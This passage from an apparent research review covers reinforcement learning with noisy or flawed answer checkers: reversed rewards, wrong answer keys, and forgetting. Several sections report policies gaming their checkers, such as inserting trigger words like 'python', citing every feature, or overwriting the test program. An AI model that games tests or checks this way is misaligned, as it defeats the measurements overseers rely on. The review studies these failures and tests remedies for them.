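Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, obtained similar results on a programming task with 374 training problems. Each time a problem came up, they decided at random whether to reverse the test results for the whole group of replies. Without reversals, Qwen3 8B's score, based mainly on the share of tests passed, averaged 0.890 late in training. The score stayed within one percentage point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, was 2.0 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. These differences are uncertain.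 The 95% interval for the effect at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. If this happens to a share s of groups, the average advantage is

(1 − s)A − sA = (1 − 2s)A

which is 0.6A at s = 20%. This is J again, because J = 1 − 2s when the checker reverses right and wrong verdicts equally often.

Lv and colleagues expected reversing the checker's verdicts on individual replies to matter less than reversing them on all replies to a question. Plesner and colleagues found the opposite, though most of their comparisons used only one or two runs. At a reversal rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B's best score fell by 0.9 points with whole-question reversals, 3.6 with reversals on individual replies and 4.6 with reversals of individual test results.

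Groups in which every reply is right may explain the difference. If all eight replies earn 1, reversing every reward in the group makes them all 0, and every advantage is still zero. If only one reward changes to 0, GRPO gives that reply an advantage of −2.6 and the other seven +0.4, although all eight advantages should be zero. If each reward has a 10% chance of being reversed, 57% of such groups contain at least one reversal. All-correct groups become more common as the model improves.

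### Models that failed with less noise

Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less noise. Lv and colleagues found that its accuracy on MATH-500 dropped to 0 when they reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions. J was still 0.4, so the formula predicts slower learning rather than collapse, as Gupta and Joshi point out. Llama also did much worse than Qwen with correct rewards, and Lv and colleagues attribute both results to Llama's weaker reasoning ability.

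Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared the two model families more systematically in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, mislabeling up to 90% of the training questions. The wrong labels did little harm to Qwen models in mathematics and science. But once at least half the labels were wrong, Llama models did worse on new mathematics problems, as did Qwen models on new graph puzzles. Pretraining data contain few graph puzzles, so the difference seems to depend on what a model has already learned and not only on its family.

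Llama's training reward was similar whatever the share of wrong labels, which suggests that it was memorising them. In a separate test with eight correctly labelled mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B came close to its maximum training reward after 55 training steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 and improved much more on new problems. Llama's intermediate reasoning also supported its final answers less often than Qwen's did. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model could improve despite wrong labels when Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned it beforehand on examples with explicit reasoning. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone did not have this effect.

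The formula with J treats each question separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Correct rewards on most questions can therefore outweigh wrong ones on the rest if the network learns general methods, but not if it memorises an answer for each question.

### Wrong answer keys

J can be negative for some questions even when it is positive for the dataset as a whole. If the key lists a wrong answer to a question, the checker accepts that answer and rejects every right one, so J is negative for that question whenever the policy can produce the listed answer. As the policy gives the listed answer more often, the checker accepts a larger share of the policy's wrong answers, and J falls towards −1.

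*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and others, 2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained only on supposedly wrong answers, came within 5% of the MATH-500 accuracy it reached with correct ones. This suggested that even a wrong key hardly matters, but Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of those answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers and the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had marked an equivalent form of the key's answer as wrong.

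They then had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem and compared these with the "wrong" labels using a symbolic checker and GPT-5 as a judge. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 questions. They found no errors in a final sample of 100 judgements.

The model trained on the cleaned labels, all of them wrong, scored below one trained on correct labels by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME problems and 8.5 on problems from AMC, another mathematics competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. It still beat the untrained model on the first attempt, but solved fewer problems than that model when both had several attempts at each. The correct labels removed in cleaning therefore seem to explain part of the earlier result, but not why wholly wrong labels can improve first-attempt accuracy.

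The wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, so it could easily learn to reproduce them. Its average training reward was about two and a half times as high as with correct labels. Its replies were also shorter and became less varied. Smaller shares of wrong labels did less harm, with an average loss of 1.5 points at 10%. With 50% wrong labels, none of the five modified training methods that Zhu and Kang tried did consistently better than plain GRPO. One of them corrects the rewards using the true error rate, but it assumes that errors occur independently at random, and these errors depended on the question.

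Zhu and Kang also studied human annotators' mistakes in BIRD, a dataset of questions with matching database queries written in SQL. They checked 600 of its training examples and found errors in 372 (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and on corrected ones. On a corrected test set, the models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate. Because so many of the original examples had errors, this experiment doesn't show how much a few wrong keys would reduce accuracy.

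### Wrong answers the model can and cannot produce

The harm from a wrong key depends on whether the model ever gives the listed answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label "active" if the model can produce it and "inactive" if it can't. If the key to an addition problem lists "purple", no reply earns a reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the key lists a wrong number that the model gives once in ten attempts, training makes the model give that number more often.

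An image classifier has no such protection, because every wrong label counts in its loss, and with enough training it can fit them all.

Yang and colleagues define an inactive label as one with a probability of exactly zero. A softmax never assigns a probability of zero, so in practice the distinction between active and inactive labels is a matter of degree. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight samples, but when it does, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +2.6.

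They tested both kinds by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive labels, they replaced the right answer with text the model was very unlikely to write. For active labels, they used a wrong answer the model had just given, so a wrong answer always earned a reward. This is harsher than a fixed wrong key, which the model might not match every time it sees the problem. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge.

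| Wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Before training, the model scored 24.8 in mathematics and 27.7 in the other subjects. With 90% inactive labels it still improved a great deal, but with 90% active labels it ended up worse than before. At proportions between 30% and 70%, scores with the two kinds of label differed by less than two points in mathematics but by up to eight points in the other subjects.

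Inactive labels seem to hurt training beyond reducing the number of usable problems. With 10% inactive labels, the model had 720 usable problems and scored 44.5 in mathematics. In another run, half of the 4,000 problems had inactive labels, and the model scored only 40.5 despite having 2,000 usable problems. The comparison is not controlled, so the reason for the lower score is unclear.

Random keys are a borderline case because a model would seldom match them. Zhu and Kang used keys such as random integers between 1 and 1,000. Training on them left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, whereas inactive labels would have changed nothing. Rare matches may be the cause. In a group of 16, a single reply that matches by chance gets an advantage of +3.9, and the other 15, including any correct ones, get −0.26. Unlike in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, there were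 no correct labels to counteract this.

### Learning the right answer despite a wrong key

Yang and colleagues trained a model with half the labels wrong. They found that early in training, the model's most common answer became right more often even on the wrongly labelled questions, because training on the correctly labelled ones improved its answers to the others. Later, its accuracy on the wrongly labelled questions fell behind its accuracy on the rest.

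Their theorem gives a limit for this early improvement. It assumes that the right answer starts out more probable than the wrong label, and requires the share of wrong labels to be below

γG(c) / ( γG(c) + G(n) )

G(c) and G(n) are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled questions, and γ measures how much a step on correctly labelled questions helps with wrongly labelled ones. If G(c) and G(n) are equal, the limit is 50% at γ = 1 and 20% at γ = 0.25. A model whose learning carries over poorly between questions would therefore fail with fewer wrong labels, which may partly explain Llama's collapse.

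Yang and colleagues used the early improvement to correct the labels. They replaced a question's original label with the model's most common answer when that answer had stayed the same for some time and was becoming more frequent. With half the labels wrong, this raised the average mathematics score from 36.1 to 44.9 when the wrong labels were inactive and from 35.5 to 41.9 when they were active. With 90% active labels, it raised the score only to 25.1, about the same as before training.

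Keeping only the examples with a small loss, a common remedy for wrong labels in classification, cut the score from 35.5 to 18.1 when half the labels were wrong and active. A small loss suggests that a classifier's label is correct, but in GRPO it often means that the replies to a question were all marked right or all marked wrong, so the model learns nothing from that question.

### Why random rewards improved Qwen models

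Rewards unrelated to correctness have J = 0 and should teach the model nothing on average. But *Spurious Rewards* reported that random rewards improved Qwen models' performance in mathematics, in some cases about as much as correct rewards did. Its explanation was that training brings out reasoning habits from pretraining. The stock-phrase experiment of Lv and colleagues supports part of this explanation, since accuracy rose without any check of the answers. However, those phrases are associated with careful reasoning, while a random reward is not tied to any particular kind of reply.

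Clipping could make random rewards favor some tokens over others. PPO and GRPO typically discard an upward push on a token's probability once it has risen by more than about 20% within one round of updates, and a downward push once it has fallen by that much. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. A token at 0.90 can't reach its upper limit, which would be 1.08. Clipping therefore blocks some of the downward pushes on the common token but none of the upward ones, so random rewards can make common tokens even more common. This improves accuracy if the model's usual approach is a good one.

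Clipping can only have this effect when the policy takes several steps on the same replies, because the probabilities have not yet changed at the first step. Zhu and Kang took one step per batch in their basic runs, so clipping could hardly have had any effect. They also used random answer keys rather than rewards drawn by coin flip. The collapse in their runs therefore doesn't refute the reported gains from random rewards.

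A third explanation is contamination, meaning that Qwen's pretraining data included test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contamination makes results on these benchmarks unreliable, and notes that the gains from noisy and random rewards do not carry over to Llama or OLMo, another open model. Memorised answers could make a small change in the model's habits look like better reasoning.

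But contamination probably isn't the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards improved both Qwen and Llama on two kinds of logic task that the models could already do fairly well. The rewards did not help Llama in mathematics, or either model on harder logic tasks. This suggests that random rewards help when a model already has suitable skills, whether or not it has seen the test questions.

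Even Qwen models don't always benefit from random or reversed verdicts. Rad and colleagues found that random verdicts raised Qwen2.5-3B's success rate in programming by only 0.6 points, and Qwen2.5-7B's performance in mathematics collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on half the questions. The studies used different models, tasks and training settings, and no single explanation accounts for all the results.

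### Which disagreements remain

Zhu and Kang object that Lv and colleagues studied rewards that change at random, while real checkers usually apply fixed rules. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between their findings. Correct rewards on other questions, or on later visits to the same question, can outweigh a randomly reversed reward, but a wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time.

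The losses are also closer to each other than the papers' titles suggest. On MATH-500, Lv and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8 points when rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions. With half the labels wrong, the best of the modified methods that Zhu and Kang tested lost a little over 3 points. The losses seem further apart because the first is compared with a total gain of about 70 points, and the second with the much smaller gain from correct labels over a reward for format alone.

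Separating the kinds of error does not explain why Llama collapsed under reversals that Qwen tolerated or how random rewards can help, or show whether random errors only slow training down. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes and no clipping, in which random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so some of that loss came from the training method.

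## Answer checkers with a flaw the model can learn to trigger

A flaw in the checker can reward the same trick on every question, whereas a wrong answer key rewards only one wrong answer to one question. If a checker accepts any reply that contains a certain word, the policy can get full reward without solving the problem, and each rewarded reply makes the policy more likely to use that word. The share of wrong answers that the checker accepts then rises during training, but the analysis with J treats it as fixed.

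### Planting a flaw in a correct checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums perfectly, so they could alter the checker in one known way and still measure how many answers were really right. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used four replies to each of 64 new questions, so the models could not memorise the answers.

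They sorted the runs into four outcomes:

- Ideal: accuracy rises as it does with a correct checker.
- Delay: accuracy rises more slowly but ends at a similar level.
- Plateau: accuracy rises, then stops well short of that level.
- Collapse: accuracy falls during training, sometimes to almost nothing.

The table gives the percentage of new sums that each model got right on a single attempt.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
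|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects replies with a common formula mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any reply containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

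Random errors did fairly little harm, except that OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its right answers. Rejecting a common format did almost no harm, because the models stopped using that format. Checkers that accepted wrong answers in a predictable way did much more harm. A checker that tolerated near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly every reply then earned a reward of 1, which left the models little to learn from.

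The pattern was the same in repeated runs with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" ended differently

With the "Certainly" flaw, the models opened their replies with that word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. Once nearly all replies contained the word, the checker no longer distinguished right sums from wrong ones, and accuracy stopped rising. Some of Qwen's improvement to 64.3% may come from greater consistency rather than better arithmetic, since sampling the untrained model less randomly raises its accuracy to 53.3%.

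With "python", the models wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. In one reply to the sum above, the output was −33.054, while the right answer is 79.637. Training reinforced this way of answering, and the models stopped doing the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the sampled replies y that contain t

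Here A* is the group-relative advantage that a correct checker would have given. If one of four replies is right, its true advantage is +1.73 and that of each wrong reply is −0.58. If the trigger appears in the right reply and one wrong reply, C(t) is +0.58. If it appears only in two wrong replies, C(t) is −0.58. A positive C(t) means that replies with the trigger are better than average.

To test whether this predicts the outcome, they picked 51 three-token phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's replies. For each phrase, they trained a separate model with a checker that accepted any reply containing that phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

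| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even when they were fairly rare, because right answers often contained them, and accuracy plateaued. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse, while rarer ones disappeared and did no harm. In one case of collapse, the model trained on "reason step by" repeated its instructions, which contain those words, and never answered.

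The "rare" trick in this experiment still appears in about one reply in twenty. The experiment doesn't show what happens to a trick that appears once in 10,000 replies, although one run where the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start did collapse completely.

### Narrower tolerances and a checker that rejects English

A checker that makes fewer errors can produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted near misses and halved its range, so that it accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. The models trained with the narrower checker ended up worse than those trained with the original, especially OLMo.

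A checker that accepts errors on only one side of the right answer may push the model towards overestimating or underestimating. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the model makes small mistakes. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, the model is safest aiming for 100. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, the model is safest aiming for about 105.

Conversely, a checker can be wrong about nearly every right answer without ruining training. In another run, the checker rejected all replies in English, which at first meant almost all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept to English but inserted repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a delay. A model can learn despite such a checker only if it can give the right answer in a form the checker accepts. If the checker rejected every answer in some subject, the model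 would have nothing to learn from in that subject.

Some flaws are also hard to exploit. A checker that accepted any reply within a certain range of lengths only delayed most runs. It did more harm when the range was close to 300 tokens, which is about the length that replies reach under a correct checker.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial reward errors

Policy-gradient training pushes each output up or down by its probability times its advantage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses this to sort reward errors by their effect on the true reward. It adds a term for the similarity between outputs, because making one output more likely does the same for others that the model represents in a similar way.

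A reward error is usually benign if the mistaken reward is still below the policy's average reward. For example, if the average is 0.5 and a wrong answer gets 0.3 instead of 0, that answer still loses probability. An error on a very improbable output is also benign, because its effect on the update is tiny. But the proof of this second claim covers a fixed length of training, and the maximum starting probability it allows for the output shrinks exponentially as that length increases.

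An error is harmful if it gives a bad output a higher reward than the best output. Even a moderate reward can do harm if the bad output is common, because the policy may get stuck on it for a long time.

A checker's error can even speed up learning, by taking reward away from a mediocre output. In the paper's simulations, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose these start with probabilities of 0.1%, 93.9% and 6%. The average reward is then 0.692. The push on an output is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.939 × 0.108 = 0.101 for the mediocre output and 0.001 × 0.308 = 0.0003 for the best. The mediocre output therefore becomes more likely relative to the best one, although its reward is lower. If the checker wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the average falls to −0.998, the push on the best output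 rises to 0.002, and no other output has a positive push.

Shang and colleagues prove that the time lost to a mediocre output can be arbitrarily long, but the conditions are extreme. With these three rewards, the mediocre output must start with a probability above 90% and the best output with one below about one in a million. The proved ratio between the two training times also grows by a factor of only about 2.9 when the best output becomes a million times rarer.

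The theory covers a simplified setting with only one input, a model that is a softmax over fixed features of each output, and training that follows the exact gradient with no sampling noise. The theorem about mediocre outputs also assumes that different outputs share no features.

An experiment by Shang and colleagues with a real language model supports the practical point. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each reply, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 only if both were satisfied. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model trained with partial credit sometimes learned only that one, while the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward learned both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including some where partial credit worked and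 the all-or-nothing reward failed.

The categories are less useful for choosing a reward model. The researchers adjusted the usual accuracy test to ignore ranking mistakes that were probably benign. This generally improved its predictions of which of 13 reward models would train the best language model, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4.

### Does the theory explain the planted flaws?

In the experiments with decimal sums, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training. The flaw that ruined the base models so had no effect on it, as one would expect of an error on a very improbable output.

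The theory also accounts for triggers that work only some of the time. If "python" earns a reward half the time, a reply that relies on it has an average reward of 0.5, and its advantage turns negative once the policy's average reward exceeds 0.5. In the experiment, training with such a checker was close to ideal. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but recovered after about step 100. This recovery makes sense because replies that do the arithmetic instead of relying on the trigger can eventually average more than 0.8.

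The three-token phrases are a harder test. A reply with the phrase and a right answer without it both earn 1, so they have the same advantage, and training reinforces the more probable one more strongly. OLMo started with about 16% right answers, so right answers without "let me verify" were about two and a half times as common as replies with it, and the phrase disappeared. But right answers were also slightly more common than replies with "reason step by", and that phrase became dominant. This may be because replies that repeat the instructions are nearly identical on every question, whereas right answers vary with the sum.

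The flawed checker gives both "Certainly" and "python" a reward of 1. Probability times advantage explains why each trigger spreads, but not why "Certainly" did so much less damage than "python". Predicting what happens to the arithmetic as a trigger spreads also requires the conditional advantage.

Neither measure captures the effect of the starting model well. When Egashira and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model with a checker that accepted near misses, the model's accuracy collapsed for most tolerances instead of reaching a plateau. They think the model could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding those answers taught it little.

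### Wrong answers that many questions share

With more than one question, training on each affects the answers to the others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with 64 single-digit multiplications and a transformer small enough that they could compute the exact probability of each of the 100 possible answers. For every question, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one. They varied how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer but kept the total number of errors fixed.

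Before reinforcement learning, the wrong answer that the checker accepted made up 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers. When every question had a different wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 questions shared one wrong answer, the share rose to 16.0% on average, and true accuracy reached only 84.0%.

All the questions share the same parameters, so when an answer is rejected on one question, training makes it less likely on every question. If an answer is accepted on only one question, training on the other 63 works against it, which doesn't happen if all of them accept it. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the network, the number of questions sharing the error no longer mattered.

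The final share averaged 16.0% over ten runs but ranged from 2% to 56%, and half of the runs ended below the starting share. At a learning rate three times higher, the share rose in all ten runs. The network had only about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers introduced the wrong answers through earlier supervised training, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in language models.

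### Measuring a checker before training

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to ordinary language-model work. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request, and a program could compute exactly which features of the request mattered. Training on the exact reward raised the explanations' average score from 0.731 to 0.871.

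One flawed checker tested only whether the features the model cited were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize irrelevant features, and the model learned to cite nearly everything. In one late example, the model cited eight features where three were enough. In that run, the checker's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667.

Before training, the researchers measured how often each checker ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The checker that ignored irrelevant features did this 21% of the time. Two other checkers gave wrong scores but made this mistake only 3% to 4% of the time, and training with them did little or no harm. At the same rate of wrong rankings, checkers that scored explanations too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low.

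However, frequent random errors did as much damage as the exploitable flaw. When the checker had a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, about 80% of its scores contained at least one error, and two runs ended at 0.678 and 0.648. The test before training predicted the kind of failure better than it predicted the size. A second implementation reproduced the direction of the results, but the loss from the exploitable checker was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally.

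### Flaws that nobody planted

Policies also find flaws in real checkers. Gupta and Joshi's review describes a language-model judge that accepted generic openings as correct answers. A policy trained against it wrote "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. Policies trained against another judge often ended up submitting empty replies. On logic puzzles where the checker tested only the predicted labels, models listed labels instead of working out the rule. Other models learned to overwrite the program that tested their code.

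A flawed checker doesn't always lead to exploitation. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs, using either a benchmark's original tests, about three per problem, or a larger set of about a hundred. The original tests accepted some programs that failed the larger set, which inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. Yet after 400 steps, the two groups of models differed by only 0.2 points on new problems.

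About half of the wrongly accepted programs contained real bugs, so faults in the larger test set can't fully explain the small difference. The share of such programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The most common category contained 55 wrong programs, all different, which suggests there was no single trick to learn. Li and colleagues think errors specific to one problem may explain the result, though nobody has measured this in Zhang's models. The models were small and the runs short, so larger models might still find something to exploit.

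Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error's structure matters more than how often it occurs. Errors that the policy can trigger often cause a plateau or collapse, whereas random ones usually cause only a delay. This distinction reconciles many of the studies, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few trained a policy with more than 32 billion parameters, most used mathematics, and several of the main results come from a single run or a single pair of policy and judge. The review's distinction between random and systematic errors also comes from Egashira and colleagues, so the two papers' agreement on it is not fully independent.

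### Remedies tested during training

A developer who can run a correct checker only occasionally can alternate it with the flawed one. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct checker once every ten steps, runs that would have reached a plateau mostly recovered and were only delayed. Runs that would have collapsed still did, but slightly more slowly. Using the correct checker every second step prevented the collapse.

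In most cases, the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The flawed checker then accepted every answer, so the models learned only from the training steps that used the correct checker.

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies, including this one, that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning. The other six tested the following defences.

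| Remedy | Result during training | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the judge on known tricks | Prevented all eight collapses | A new search still found tricks that worked 9–31% of the time |
| Use a judge that only classifies answers | The policy did not exploit it, unlike a judge that wrote out its reasoning | Tested on mathematics |
| Test logic answers for shortcuts as well | Checker's score stayed close to the true score | Closes one kind of loophole |
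| Remove cheating from earlier fine-tuning data | Models no longer inherited the habit | Does not stop them from discovering it |
| Lower the advantage of replies whose internal activations resemble cheating | Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% | The model still solved only 12% of problems |
| Score reasoning steps only when every final answer is wrong | Avoided the exploitation seen when step scores were the whole reward | Does not correct errors in checking final answers |

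Each study covered one task or a few models. Methods that correct for a known rate of random error can't be relied on to handle this kind of flaw. Nobody has tested them against an error that the policy can trigger, and one of them failed when the answer keys were systematically wrong.

A KL penalty can also reduce accuracy. In the multiplication experiment, it kept the mix of right and wrong accepted answers close to that of the starting model. When each question had its own accepted wrong answer, training without the penalty nearly eliminated those answers and reached 97.8% accuracy, compared with 82.1% under a strong penalty.

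How well a repair to the checker works depends on which errors it removes. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers, counted across all questions. One removed a single wrong answer that the checker accepted for every question, and the other removed wrong answers that it accepted for only one or a few questions. Accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second, and the gap grew to 38 points at the higher learning rate. The flawed checker's reward was at least 0.973 in all cases, so it could not be used to tell which repair worked better.

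## The same task trained both ways

Fine-tuning a model on one task can change how it performs other tasks, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen even if every training answer is correct. Several studies have trained one copy of a model with supervised fine-tuning and another with reinforcement learning on the same task, then tested both on other tasks.

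### Forgetting at similar performance on the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools in separate runs. They also taught a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. For supervised fine-tuning in mathematics and chemistry, stronger models wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept those with the right final answer. Reinforcement learning used the same prompts and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

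A model that has learned less has usually forgotten less, so comparing one run of each method would be misleading. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best results at each level of accuracy on the new task. As that accuracy rose, scores on the old tasks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. They fell most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones. Supervised runs in chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off.

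Chen and colleagues found a similar gap with other tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and the number puzzle Countdown. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote the answers for supervised training, and the researchers removed the incorrect ones. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

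| Model and trained task | Supervised gain | Supervised loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

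Supervised training also made the model worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, the Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons before training. It won none after supervised training on Countdown, and 42.0% after reinforcement learning.

### Does distance from the original model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under both methods. The best one they found was KL(π₀ ‖ π), the KL divergence between the original policy π₀ and the fine-tuned policy π, averaged over prompts from the new task. A developer can measure it without any data from the old tasks.

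The researchers tested this on an image task small enough to run hundreds of times. The network is given a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so for a 3, the answers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are all correct. They first trained the network on 500 digits and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. In one supervised version, they labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. In the reinforcement learning version, they rewarded any correct answer.

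Many policies can solve this task perfectly, and some are much further from the original network than others. Suppose the original network is shown a 3 and gives each odd digit a probability of 0.16 and each even digit 0.04. One new policy raises the probabilities of the odd digits equally until they total 0.99, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.43. Another gives 0.99 to the digit 1 and divides the rest among the other digits in their original proportions, and its KL divergence is 3.43. Both policies are right at least 99% of the time.

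When the researchers plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the results for both methods and for different choices of supervised labels fell on one curve. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96. The size of the change in the network's parameters predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58.

The researchers also worked out ideal supervised targets by finding the distribution closest to the original network's among those that are always right. In the example, these targets give each odd digit a probability of 0.2. Supervised training on them caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. A supervised loss can therefore preserve old abilities if its targets are close enough to what the model already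 does.

The evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting is weaker for language models. Shenfeld and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.71 in their language-model experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, equivalent to an R² of 0.27 for a straight-line fit. In their data, reinforcement learning had both the smallest divergences and the least forgetting, but KL divergence was less reliable for ranking supervised runs. When one small Qwen model was trained on MMLU, a run with a KL divergence of 3.0 lost 14.0 points on other tasks, while a run with a divergence of 9.2 lost 11.9.

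*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but with only six runs for each combination of model and task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the internal circuits of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the circuits behind the model's earlier abilities than supervised learning did, but it learned the new task more slowly.

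### Why reinforcement learning stays close to its starting point

With rewards of 1 and 0, reinforcement learning reinforces the correct answers among the policy's own samples. Let p be the policy's current success rate and π⁺ the distribution that remains after discarding its wrong answers. For any distribution q that contains only right answers,

KL(q ‖ π) = KL(q ‖ π⁺) − log p

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only if q = π⁺. So of all the distributions that are always right, π⁺ is the closest to the current policy in this direction of KL. A supervised dataset written by someone else can be much further away.

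Shenfeld and colleagues proved that repeated steps toward such targets lead to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one. The proof assumes that the policy fits each target almost exactly and that the available policies form a family with convenient mathematical properties, which neural networks generally lack. Ordinary gradient steps can also favour whichever correct answer is already more common. The theorem therefore explains why the policy tends to stay close to its starting point, but real runs can still lose variety.

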